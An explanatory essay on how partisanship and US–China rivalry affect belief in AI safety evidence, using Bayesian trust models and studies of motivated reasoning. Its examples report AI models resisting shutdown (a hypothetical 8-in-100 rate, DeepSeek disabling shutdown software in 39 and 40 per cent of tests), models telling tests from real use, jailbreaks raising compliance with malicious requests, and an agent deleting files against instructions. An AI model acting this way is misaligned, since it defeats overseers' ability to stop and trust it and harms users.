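# How party politics and national rivalry shape the reception of AI safety evidence

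## What political coding of evidence means

Political coding happens when people come to associate a finding with one party, country or camp and judge it partly by that association. Researchers have studied it mostly in disputes over vaccines and climate change. It now also affects evidence about AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including unintended harm and loss of human control. Parties and governments have a stake in how people receive this evidence because it bears on how far governments should restrain AI companies and on how the United States, China and Europe compete.

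Suppose an AI model ignored an instruction to stop in 8 of 100 test runs. Different groups could present this same number in different contexts. The lab that built the model might publish it in the technical notes for a new release. A government tester might publish it about a model from a rival country. A campaign group might cite it to call for licences, which would require companies to get permission before selling powerful models.

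| Who presents it | What they might call it | What it seems to support |
|---|---|---|
| The lab that built the model | A known limitation | Leaving the testing to the lab |
| A government tester, about a rival country's model | A security risk | Avoiding foreign models |
| A campaign group | Loss of control | Licences for AI companies |

A listener can react to the finding itself, its source, its label, and the remedy it seems to support. The label includes the frame, which is the aspect of the finding that a speaker chooses to stress, such as security, jobs or competition. The remedy matters even when nobody states one, because listeners can usually guess which policy a finding would support.

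All four appeared together in September 2025, when NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presented tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body that was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. In a statement published with the figures, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and described reliance on foreign AI as "dangerous and shortsighted". Someone who doubts the 94 per cent figure may be doubting the test, the US government, the word "adversary" or the advice to buy American.

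Research on lawmaking supports keeping these apart. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 American state legislators and followed AI bills through Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identified four possible triggers of party conflict: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue falls into. In Idaho, advocates of openness about software that assesses defendants before trial presented the issue as AI governance rather than criminal justice reform, and won support from both parties. All the bills in the case studies passed, so they cannot show how often a trigger caused a bill to fail.

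Political coding is broader than the "politicization of science", which Bolsen and Druckman define in *Competition over the Politicization of Science* as exploiting the inherent uncertainty of science to promote an agenda. Politicization in this sense requires someone to exploit that uncertainty, but coding can happen even when nobody does, for instance when a careful scientist publishes the 8-in-100 result and readers notice only which politician shared it.

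### The swap test

Researchers can detect political coding by keeping a finding the same, changing its source, label or proposed remedy, and checking whether people's belief in the finding changes. For example, they can randomly assign people to read different versions of the same announcement about an AI model, then ask how likely the model is to ignore an instruction to stop.

The three presentations in the table would make a poor experiment because they change the source, label and remedy at once. The government version also changes whose model it is, which is part of the finding. A better experiment would name the same model in every version and change only one feature, such as the publisher.

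Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attributing the result to the campaign group instead of the government tester lowers Democrats' average estimate by 5 points and Republicans' by 20. The 5-point drop common to both parties could be ordinary caution about campaigners. The further 15-point drop occurs only among Republicans, which is the sign of coding by party.

In *Party Over Policy*, Cohen (2003) used a design of this kind to study attitudes to welfare policy. He recruited students with strong political views and gave them a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare plan. One version of the plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added food stamps, housing subsidies and college tuition; the other paid $250 with none of these extras. Half the students read that 95 per cent of House Democrats backed the plan, and the other half read that 95 per cent of House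 Republicans did. Each attribution was a cue, a signal from which people learn where their side stands. On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals gave the plan 5.46 on average when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives gave it 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when Democrats did. The generosity of the plan had no direct effect on either group.

The students did not think they had decided this way. They rated the details of the proposal as a large influence (5.71 out of 7) and the views of the typical Democrat or Republican as a small one (3.25). Asking people whether politics sways them therefore cannot replace the swap.

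There are two reasons for caution in applying Cohen's result to AI. First, Cohen studied a small group of committed partisans, and later work has found limits to the effect. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a study in which clear policy information made people less likely to follow their party, while encouragement to think harder made no measurable difference. Second, Cohen mainly asked whether people supported a policy. Researchers studying how people respond to AI evidence would need to ask what they believe, since a person can accept the 8 in 100 figure and still oppose every proposed law.

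### Reactions that resemble coding

Some objections are about method, such as the sample size or the wording of the instructions. Eight failures in 100 runs is a small sample, and by the usual 95 per cent standard it fits a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 15 per cent. On wording, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports work by Fangcun AI, a Beijing group that ran 34 evaluations on a DeepSeek model. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests when warned that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2 per cent when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. It is therefore reasonable to ask exactly what the model was told, whatever one's politics. Raising such an objection becomes political coding when a person does so only against results they dislike, though the objection may still be correct.

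It is also fair to trust an evaluation less when the evaluator has a financial interest. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The terms set a fee in advance that did not depend on the outcome, and they barred DeepSeek from revising or vetoing the findings. Fangcun took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, so a reader may reasonably trust it somewhat more. Distrusting both evaluators because they are Chinese has nothing to do with financial interest.

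It also matters which way a source's interest runs. A paying client would presumably like good news, but Concordia AI reported that the model, without added safeguards, interfered with its own shutdown in 40 per cent of the relevant cases. That comes close to a report against interest, meaning a finding that one would expect its source to deny or play down, and it deserves more credit than praise from the same evaluator would. Cohen accidentally found a similar effect when students in both camps rated a plan more highly if it went against the expected leanings of the party behind it.

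People who agree on the facts can still disagree about policy because their values differ. Two people may accept that a model ignored 8 instructions in 100, yet one wants licences and the other thinks licences would entrench the largest companies or delay useful medicine. This is not political coding, because neither has misjudged the evidence. To distinguish the two, researchers need separate survey questions about the model's behaviour and about the law.

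People may also simply not know about the finding. Someone who says that AI models do as they are told may never have heard otherwise, and the remedy is to tell them and ask again. If most people change their minds no matter who tells them, the gap was due to a lack of information.

### What the evidence is and who can check it

AI safety evidence comes in a few main forms. Laboratory tests record what a model does in a controlled setting, and are run by developers and by outside groups such as Fangcun. Incident reports describe what went wrong in real use, and often rely on the companies' own accounts. For example, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites companies' security analyses as evidence that state-linked hackers use AI tools. Expert warnings are judgements about what may happen, made by single scientists or by large panels such as the one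 behind that report, which had over 100 contributing experts. Government evaluations come from bodies such as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested a Chinese model together in July 2026 (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

Outsiders can rarely check any of this in full. Developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays private, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security. Building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so no university can build a second one to see whether the result recurs. The leading companies also have internal systems that are more capable than anything they sell.

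Outside evaluators have limited access to AI developers' systems. According to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, most of their assessments rely on public information and products. When a developer grants more access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators typically have little time as well. Sometimes there are no published results to examine. The research firm SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 31 of 857 models from nine Chinese developers, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), though the companies may have run tests they didn't publish.

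A scientist with a public account could perhaps repeat the 100 runs in the invented finding, if the lab had not changed the model since, but could not see whether the lab had tried ten versions of the test and published the mildest. Even full access would not settle everything, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Both Chinese evaluations of DeepSeek reported signs of this.

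### When a coded reaction is reasonable

People who cannot check a finding rely on source trust, their estimate of how likely a source is to report the truth regardless of its own interests. Those estimates differ between parties and countries, sometimes for good reasons, so a reaction can count as politically coded under the swap test and still be sensible.

*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* gave some American adults misinformation about an unfamiliar vaccine, then a correction attributed to either Democratic or Republican leaders. The correction made people in both parties see the vaccine as less harmful, but only when it was attributed to their own side's leaders. This is coding by party, but the result doesn't show why it happens. It could reflect identity-protective reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to stay in good standing with one's group. It could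 equally come from people who want the truth and think their own leaders are more likely to tell it. *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation (2019)* makes the same argument about the American divide over climate change, finding the data equally consistent with citizens who seek accurate beliefs but disagree about which evidence is credible.

The swap test can show that the source of evidence matters to people, but not why. A better sign that distrust is reasonable is that it changes with the source's record. A sceptic of CAISI could point out that the Trump administration's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, which may partly explain why it reports so much bad news about them. The same sceptic should also take account of *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), in which CAISI judged that a Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight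 model (one that anyone can download) at its release. Even that finding does not run entirely against CAISI's interests, since a strong Chinese rival is also an argument for American urgency.

Disliking licences is no reason to think that the model obeyed, and doubting a problem because one dislikes the remedy is called solution aversion. But a listener may fairly suspect that a group that wants licences went looking for results that support licensing. One proposed answer is to separate scientific claims clearly from political ones. *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat* attributes to theorists of science and democracy the idea that this could reduce the divide in trust. Bengio and colleagues take a similar approach and make no specific policy recommendations.

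### Sorting, polarization and coding by country

Prolonged coding by party can produce party sorting, a growing match between people's party and their view on an issue. People often confuse sorting with polarization, in which views move further apart. Fiorina uses an imaginary electorate of 300 to show the difference in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*.

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
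|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 liberals, 30 conservatives | 100 moderates | 30 liberals, 70 conservatives |
| After polarization alone | 105 liberals, 45 conservatives | None | 45 liberals, 105 conservatives |
| After sorting alone | 100 liberals | 100 moderates | 100 conservatives |

Polarization alone moves people out of the middle, but 30 per cent of each party still dissents from the party's majority. If people only sort by party, the dissenters disappear from both parties, but the country has as many liberals, moderates and conservatives as before. Opinion on AI could sort in the same way. If the number of Republicans who stop worrying about models that ignore instructions equals the number of Democrats who start, a gap opens between the parties but the national average doesn't change.

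Fiorina holds that the American public has mainly sorted, and that politicians and activists do so first. On abortion, party convention delegates had begun to diverge before 1973, but ordinary Democrats and Republicans began to separate only after 1992. Levendusky, in *The Partisan Sort*, also finds that most voters sorted without becoming more extreme. Others think this distinction between sorting and polarization is overdrawn. Government Executive's *What If the Pundits Are Right After All?* (2013), a reply to Fiorina, argues from survey data that they are two sides of one phenomenon and that Americans became more polarized as they sorted. Mason (2015) adds that sorting increases social polarization, the antagonism between the parties' supporters, which can grow even where their opinions do not move apart.

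Coding by country can affect members of both parties in the same way. If Americans of both parties believe the 8-in-100 result less when a Beijing group publishes it, comparing Democrats with Republicans won't reveal the effect, but changing the tester's nationality will. Country coding also tends to shift the dispute from what a model did to whose model it was. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) complained that Washington and Beijing spent a week in July 2026 arguing over whose models other countries should use, when in its view the most important news was about a model's behaviour. Country coding can even lead people to reject evidence that favours their own side. An American who dismisses Chinese testers on principle must also dismiss Fangcun's bad news about a Chinese model, though the same person might readily have believed it from CAISI.

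## Why the same evidence moves some listeners and not others

Suppose one American believes a test result from CAISI and another dismisses it. The doubter may be going along with friends, may have reason to distrust CAISI, or may dislike the policy that the result seems to support. Researchers have developed an explanation from each possibility, and the same arithmetic applies to all three.

Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, and it is easiest to use with odds. A listener multiplies the odds they gave before hearing the evidence (the prior odds) by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the danger is real divided by its probability if the danger is not. Someone who puts the chance of a danger at 20 per cent has prior odds of 1 to 4. Evidence that is three times as probable if the danger is real raises the odds to 3 to 4, a chance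 of about 43 per cent. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

Kahan (2016), a professor of law and psychology at Yale, points out in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* that Bayes' theorem does not include a method for determining the likelihood ratio. The explanations differ on how listeners arrive at it.

| Explanation | What sets the weight of a finding | What should change the reaction |
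|---|---|---|
| Identity-protective reasoning | Whether accepting it fits the position of the listener's group | A change in where the group stands |
| Unequal source trust | How far the listener expects the source to report the truth | A different source, or news about its record |
| Solution aversion | Whether the listener likes the remedy | A different remedy |

### Staying in step with a group

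Kahan argues that one citizen's view of climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate or the law, but can greatly affect that citizen's friendships and reputation once a position on the question signals membership in a group. He therefore considers it perfectly rational for the individual to credit evidence according to how well it fits the group's position. He thinks people do this without noticing.

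People who reason in this way base the likelihood ratio on how accepting a finding would affect their standing. A listener whose friends regard talk of dangerous AI as hysteria would give the invented 8-in-100 result a ratio close to 1, and repeating the test 10,000 times would not raise it. Kahan predicts that opposing groups will not converge, however much valid evidence they receive, unless something changes what they stand to lose by accepting it.

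This happens only when a position on an issue has become a badge of group membership. *Key Insight*, from Kahan's research team, the Cultural Cognition Project, gives climate change, gun control, nuclear power, the HPV vaccine and fracking as examples. Positions on a new subject may become badges quickly. Kahan cites experiments in which people with no earlier opinion of nanotechnology split along group lines after reading about it, apparently because their groups already differed over technological risk in general. Evidence about AI could divide people in the same way.

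Identity-protective reasoning is easy to confuse with confirmation bias, in which people judge the strength of new evidence by whether it fits what they already believe. For example, someone convinced that AI models obey instructions might conclude that a tester who reports otherwise is incompetent. The two look alike because group membership shapes both people's earlier beliefs and their reactions to new evidence. Kahan separates them by changing what a finding means for the group and checking whether people weigh it differently. If they were only defending an existing belief, the change should make no difference.

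Kahan's companion essay, *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, also reports that the people who score highest on tests of deliberate reasoning are the most polarized, as one would expect if they use their skill to defend their group. But *Bayesian or biased?* found little sign that analytic thinking magnifies political bias, and more analytic people came closer to its unbiased benchmark. The argument that people lose little by holding a false belief also fits ordinary voters better than it fits a minister deciding whether to restrict an AI model, who has much more to lose.

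### A model of unequal trust

Druckman and McGrath argued in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* that loyalty may not be needed to explain why the same evidence moves some listeners and not others. A small model shows how far differences in which sources people trust can, alone, divide people who all want the truth.

Suppose two listeners each think there is a 20 per cent chance that some AI danger is real, and then hear a source report the danger. The source may be honest, following the facts but making some mistakes, or it may be alarmist, raising the alarm equally often whether or not the danger is real.

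| Chance that the source reports danger | If the danger is real | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Honest source | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Alarmist source | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Let *t* be the probability that the listener gives to the source being honest. If the danger is real, both types report it with probability 0.9, so the chance of a report is 0.9. If it is not real, the chance is 0.1*t* + 0.9(1 − *t*), which simplifies to 0.9 − 0.8*t*. The likelihood ratio of one report is therefore:

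0.9 ÷ (0.9 − 0.8*t*)

The trusting listener thinks it 90 per cent likely that the source is honest, which gives a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.18, or 5. The odds of danger rise from 1:4 to 5:4, a chance of about 56 per cent. The wary listener thinks it only 20 per cent likely that the source is honest, so the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.22, and the chance of danger rises only to about 23 per cent. Both listeners started with the same estimate, heard the same words and made no error of reasoning, but their estimates now differ by more than 30 percentage points.

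### Why repetition stops working

A natural response to the wary listener is to publish more. Assume that each report is independent of the others once we know the source's type and the truth about the danger. If the danger is real, the chance of *n* reports in a row is 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times, or 0.9ⁿ. If it is not, the chance is *t* × 0.1ⁿ + (1 − *t*) × 0.9ⁿ. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the combined ratio:

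1 ÷ [(1 − *t*) + *t* × (1/9)ⁿ]

As reports accumulate, (1/9)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the ratio rises towards a ceiling of 1/(1 − *t*). That ceiling is 10 for the trusting listener, whose belief in the danger levels off at about 71 per cent, and 1.25 for the wary listener, whose belief levels off at about 24 per cent.

| Reports heard | Trusting listener: danger is real | Trusting listener: source is honest | Wary listener: danger is real | Wary listener: source is honest |
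|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 56% | 72% | 23% | 7% |
| 2 | 69% | 65% | 24% | 5% |
| 3 | 71% | 64% | 24% | 5% |
| Any larger number | 71% | 64% | 24% | 5% |

Counting cases makes the reason for the ceiling easier to see. Out of 100 equally likely cases, the trusting listener starts with 18 that have a real danger and an honest source, 2 with a real danger and an alarmist, 72 with no danger and an honest source, and 8 with no danger and an alarmist. An honest source would not keep reporting a danger that did not exist, so a long run of reports eliminates the 72. The danger is real in 20 of the remaining 28. The wary listener starts with 4, 16, 16 and 64 cases in the same order. The same reports eliminate only the 16 with no danger and an honest source, and the danger is real in 20 of the remaining 84. Further reports from this source cannot separate those 20 from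 the other 64, because an alarmist would report danger either way.

The table also shows that both listeners trust the source less after it reports danger. Before the report, they expect an honest source to report danger only 26 per cent of the time, because they think the danger improbable, and an alarmist to report it 90 per cent of the time. A report of danger therefore lowers the trusting listener's confidence that the source is honest from 90 per cent to about 72, and the wary listener's from 20 per cent to about 7.

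How far a listener's trust in the source falls depends on how likely they already thought the danger was. If the trusting listener had first thought it 80 per cent likely, the same report would have lowered their trust only from 90 to 88 per cent. So people who trusted a source equally can come to disagree about its honesty only because they disagreed about the danger. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), the economists Noor and Yang prove a general version of the rule behind this model and show that a form of confirmation bias follows from it.

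Noor and Yang illustrate the effect with a text message asking for money. In their example, a relative asks two times in three when in need and one time in three when not, while an acquaintance asks two times in 10,000 when in need and one time in 10,000 when not. Both requests are twice as probable when the sender is in need, so a fully trusting recipient would draw the same conclusion from either. But if the recipient allows for a 1 per cent chance of a scam, the ratio stays near 2 for the relative's message and falls to barely more than 1 for the acquaintance's. The more surprising a report is, the more a small doubt about the messenger weakens it, even when the messenger is honest. Reports that an AI model has resisted shutdown are probably weakened in this way among people who think that models simply do as they are told.

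The ceiling holds exactly only if the alarmist raises the alarm just as often as an honest source would when the danger is real. If the alarmist did so 80 per cent of the time, a long enough run of reports would eventually reveal the difference, but after ten reports the wary listener's belief would have reached only 31 per cent. If the alarmist always reports danger, the trusting listener's belief peaks at about 66 per cent after two reports and then drifts back towards 20 per cent, because an honest source would occasionally have missed even a real danger. Listeners may therefore reasonably start to doubt a source that never publishes anything reassuring.

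### Reports against interest

Instead of an alarmist, the dishonest source could be one that prefers to deny danger, such as a company that wants to sell the model. It reports danger only 10 per cent of the time, whether or not the danger is real. If there is no danger, honest and dishonest sources both report it with probability 0.1. If there is danger, the probability of a report is 0.9*t* + 0.1(1 − *t*). The likelihood ratio therefore becomes 1 + 8*t*.

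For the wary listener, whose trust is still 20 per cent, that ratio is 2.6. One report raises belief in the danger from 20 to about 39 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for a report from the suspected alarmist. Trust in the source also rises from 20 to about 39 per cent, because a dishonest company would seldom have published such a report. With *n* reports the ratio is *t* × 9ⁿ + (1 − *t*), which grows without limit, so the earlier ceiling no longer applies. Two reports raise the wary listener's belief in the danger to 81 per cent, and three raise it to 97 per cent.

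Good news from a suspected alarmist works the same way. If the source in the earlier model reports no danger, the wary listener's estimate of the danger falls from 20 to about 9 per cent, and their trust in the source rises from 20 to about 65 per cent. A campaign group that publishes a reassuring result can therefore expect people to take its next alarming one more seriously.

A lab's warning about its own product gains credibility as a report against interest only among listeners who think labs profit from reassuring the public. Others suspect labs of regulatory capture, exaggerating danger to obtain rules that burden smaller rivals. These listeners group the lab with the alarmists, so its warning persuades them no more than an alarmist's would. Two people who distrust the same lab equally can therefore respond quite differently to its warning if they disagree about how it makes money.

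### What the model leaves out

The ceiling applies to one source. Even if the wary listener gave each of ten sources only 20 per cent trust, their reports would together raise belief in the danger to about 64 per cent, provided the listener judged each source's honesty separately and the sources' errors were unrelated. A listener who thinks that labs, campaigners and government testers all belong to one camp will treat the ten reports as coming from a single source, and belief will again stop at 24 per cent. Political coding can therefore reduce the effect of evidence, even when nobody disputes a particular result, by leading listeners to group independent sources together.

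Repeated reports from an honest source may also be less independent than they are in the model. A lab that runs the same flawed test five times will probably make the same mistake each time. Listeners who fully trust the lab's honesty could then still have reason to be unsure about the danger.

The model also leaves out direct experience. Someone who watches an AI agent delete their files against instructions does not have to trust anyone else's account of it. The model includes only two kinds of source, while real sources often tell the truth selectively. It also assumes that listeners care only about being right. A person who wants to belong may settle on a value of *t* that avoids conflict at home, and the arithmetic works equally well with that value.

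### How the same evidence can drive people apart

In the first version of the model, a report of danger never makes anyone less worried, because the ratio can fall to 1 but no lower. Yet in some experiments, groups have moved in opposite directions after reading identical material. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed that two rational people can move apart in this way if they disagree about some further fact that affects what the evidence means. Many psychologists had taken such results as proof of irrationality.

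Their main example reinterprets a well-known experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the death penalty deters crime, and an 80 per cent chance that most experts disagree with her. Bob thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that it deters crime, and an 80 per cent chance that most experts believe it does. Both assume that a study finds the truth nine times in ten when the experts are right, but only half the time when they are wrong, because of the experts' bias. Conflicting results therefore suggest that the experts are wrong, as both Alice and Bob suspected. Alice's belief in deterrence rises from 80 to about 88 per cent, and Bob's falls from 20 to about 12.

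Similarly, a person who thinks that most AI researchers exaggerate the danger might take two contradictory safety tests as further evidence of bias in the field. Jern and colleagues also discuss a study in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a breakdown that engineers had safely contained, and each side became more certain. Supporters may have expected a safe industry to have faults and contain them, while opponents may have expected one to have no such faults. If a lab catches its model disabling a shutdown program before release, people could interpret the event in the same two ways.

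Jern and colleagues do not know what the participants in these experiments assumed, and they offer their accounts only as possibilities that the data cannot exclude. When they drew the model's settings at random, the two reasoners diverged in roughly 5 to 12 per cent of trials, so rational divergence is uncommon but not extremely rare. *Rational Irrationality* applies the same kind of model to climate change and uses experimental data to look for the factors that contribute to polarization.

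*Rational Polarization* raises a deeper objection to every explanation based on unequal trust. A standard Bayesian's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold later, weighted by probability. In the model, the wary listener expects a report of danger with probability 77 per cent, which would raise their belief to 23 per cent, and a report of no danger with probability 23 per cent, which would lower it to 9 per cent. The average is 20 per cent, where the listener began. People who can predict that a month of reading their usual news will make them less worried about AI are therefore breaking the standard rules, however much they trust each source. *Rational Polarization* still defends such people as rational, but only by abandoning the standard Bayesian assumptions.

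### Why the data rarely separate loyalty from trust

People may keep disagreeing because they are protecting a group or because they distrust a source, and the disagreement alone does not show which. Kahan predicts that opposing groups will not converge, but in the trust model, which includes no group loyalty, two listeners also remain stuck at 71 and 24 per cent.

A growing gap between parties does not prove bias either, as Kahan shows with six imaginary people. Three Democrats and three Republicans read a study on climate change, and all six judge its findings to be three times as probable if humans are the main cause as if they are not. Two of the Republicans had already read the study, so they have no reason to revise their estimates again. The third raises the probability that humans are the main cause only from 1 to 3 per cent. The Democrats' average estimate rises from about 64 to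 81 per cent, while the Republicans' stays at about 26. The gap grows from 38 points to 55, even though nobody has distorted the evidence.

Experiments that swap the source or the result can't fully isolate the effect of motivation, and neither can the swap test. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the two usual experimental designs change more than motivation. Attributing a statement to the other party gives readers a reason to feel disloyal for accepting it, but also a reason to think it less reliable. When researchers reverse a study's conclusion and keep its methods the same, readers may doubt the methods because the conclusion conflicts with what they already know.

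Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2020) uses one of the better designs. Participants first gave a figure that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then read a message that placed the answer above or below that figure, and judged whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. Because they had thought both directions equally likely, the message's direction was no evidence about the source, and a Bayesian would have trusted either message equally. Participants put more trust in messages that moved their beliefs in the direction they wanted.

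This complicates any explanation that assumes people's trust is settled before they see the evidence, since motives can apparently shape trust too. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) proposes a theory in which motives may affect both which source people think produced a message and what they conclude when the source is not in doubt.

Other results count against the loyalty explanation. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, based their test on the fact that a Bayesian reaches the same final belief whatever order the information comes in. If a party's endorsement biases how people read the arguments that follow, it should have more influence when it comes first. They found no such order effect for endorsements of ballot measures, but they did find one when they told participants to argue for a side. They suspect that politicians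 and activists, who argue constantly, may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. The ballot measures had support and opposition in both parties, so the result may not apply to issues on which the parties have already taken sides.

The trust explanation is also too flexible, because an analyst who can assume anything about what listeners think of a source can make almost any reaction look rational. Noor and Yang accept this criticism of earlier work and ask for a plausible account of why the listener would doubt the source in that particular way. Without one, saying that listeners distrust the source only restates their reaction. For AI evidence, the account would have to include something like the source's financial interest or record of false alarms.

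### Doubting the problem because of the remedy

Solution aversion concerns what people would have to do about a problem, rather than who reports it. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) proposed that people often associate a problem with one well-known remedy. If that remedy conflicts with their values, they can avoid the conflict by doubting the problem. Campbell told Duke Today (2014), "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

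In three of their four studies, Campbell and Kay traced part of Republicans' scepticism about environmental science to a clash between their values and the most commonly discussed remedies. In the fourth, people who supported gun control showed a similar scepticism about crime, where the remedy was one that liberals dislike. Solution aversion therefore predicts doubt among people of any ideology, depending on the remedy. It also predicts that the doubt will ease if the remedy changes, even if the evidence, the source and the listener's party stay the same. Someone who rejects the 8-in-100 result as an argument for licensing AI companies might accept it as an argument for spending more on research into controlling AI models.

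Kahan cites an experiment in which people with pro-market views rated the evidence for global warming as stronger after reading about geoengineering, which they could see as an alternative to limits on emissions. People with anti-market views found the evidence less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading about the need for stricter limits. Solution aversion predicts both results. Kahan, however, takes them as support for identity-protective reasoning, because the new remedy also changed what accepting the evidence would mean for each group. The experiment alone probably can't decide between the two explanations.

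A proposed remedy can also lower *t*, the listener's trust in the source. For example, a listener may suspect that a campaign group looks for results that favour licences. In the trust model, a fall in trust from 90 to 20 per cent cuts the effect of one report from 36 points to 3, even if the listener has no objection to licences themselves. A fair test would therefore have a source with no known policy preference report the finding and someone else propose the remedy. If belief in the finding still depended on the remedy, distrust of the source would be a poor explanation.

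## What experiments show about partisans and evidence

Experiments can measure how much people resist evidence, but they seldom show whether the resistance comes from loyalty or distrust. Most of these experiments concern gun control, climate change and other subjects on which American voters took sides long ago, and only a few involve AI.

### Arithmetic and gun control

The best-known experiment comes from Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. In spring 2013 they gave 1,111 American adults a table of invented results and asked what it showed. Some people read that the table came from a trial of a skin cream. Others read that it compared cities that had banned concealed handguns with cities that had not. One version of the handgun table had these numbers:

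| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in about 75 per cent of the cities with a ban and about 84 per cent of those without, so the cities with a ban did better. A reader who notices only that 223 is larger than 75, or larger than 107, will conclude the opposite. In another version the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the correct answer. Fifty-nine per cent of participants got the problem wrong.

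The researchers also gave everyone a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers. High scorers read the skin-cream table better than low scorers, whatever their politics. They read the handgun table clearly better than low scorers only when the correct answer suited their side. Among people who answered three questions correctly, those whose side the data supported were an estimated 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly than those whose side the data contradicted. Among people who answered seven correctly, the gap was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people look past a misleading first impression mainly when they dislike what it suggests.

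This result became a leading piece of evidence for Kahan's claim that the best reasoners are the most polarized, but it was imprecise. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could have been as low as 4.

Later attempts to reproduce the result have mostly failed. Ballarini and Sloman reported an early failure. Kahan objected, in an email published in *Dan Kahan tells this story* (Gelman, 2018), that their sample differed from his in size and in its spread of numeracy and ideology. A guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project also disputed whether their study, which was testing a way to reduce bias, counted as a replication.

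That objection has less force against the larger studies that followed. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, describe a study in which Persson and colleagues (2021) tested 3,000 people and found no general tendency for numeracy to magnify political bias. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested a nationally representative sample on five contentious issues. People read the tables more accurately when the result suited their politics, even after the researchers controlled for prior beliefs. But more numerate people were more accurate whether or not the result suited their politics.

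In their own experiment, Yu and Opfer asked 1,000 people for their opinion of gun control or skin cream before showing them a table. Numeracy magnified people's bias towards what they already believed, about both skin cream and handguns, but it did not magnify bias by party. Neither party has a position on skin cream, so this looks more like confirmation bias than protection of a group, and Kahan may have been measuring the same thing. The test of the group explanation was weak, though, because party was a poor guide to views on gun control in this sample.

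Yu and Opfer also presented the same data as shaded lines instead of a table. Accuracy rose from 43 to 56 per cent, and the improvement was similar for skin cream and handguns. Some of the error in these experiments therefore comes from difficulty with ratios rather than from partisanship, and clearer presentation can reduce it.

Party bias does not appear on every partisan subject. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports a similar test on 1,114 people, with tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. It found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* did find that people judged invented climate studies according to their existing attitudes. More numerate people were less biased on one of its two measures, and the result on the other was inconclusive.

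### The search for backfire

Some researchers have made the stronger claim that unwelcome evidence can backfire, leaving people more convinced of the belief it contradicts. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Nyhan and Reifler had people read a news story that seemed to support the claim that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Conservatives who also read a correction were more likely to believe the claim than those who didn't. If this effect were common, presenting evidence of AI dangers to a hostile audience would be worse than presenting nothing.

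In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter tested whether correcting a false belief can strengthen it. They found no such effect on any of 52 issues, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people, even though they concentrated on the polarized subjects where it seemed most likely.

*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) revisited the death-penalty experiment that Jern and colleagues had reinterpreted. In the original experiment, everyone read both studies and then reported how their views had changed, so there was no comparison group. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different combinations of evidence and found no backlash.

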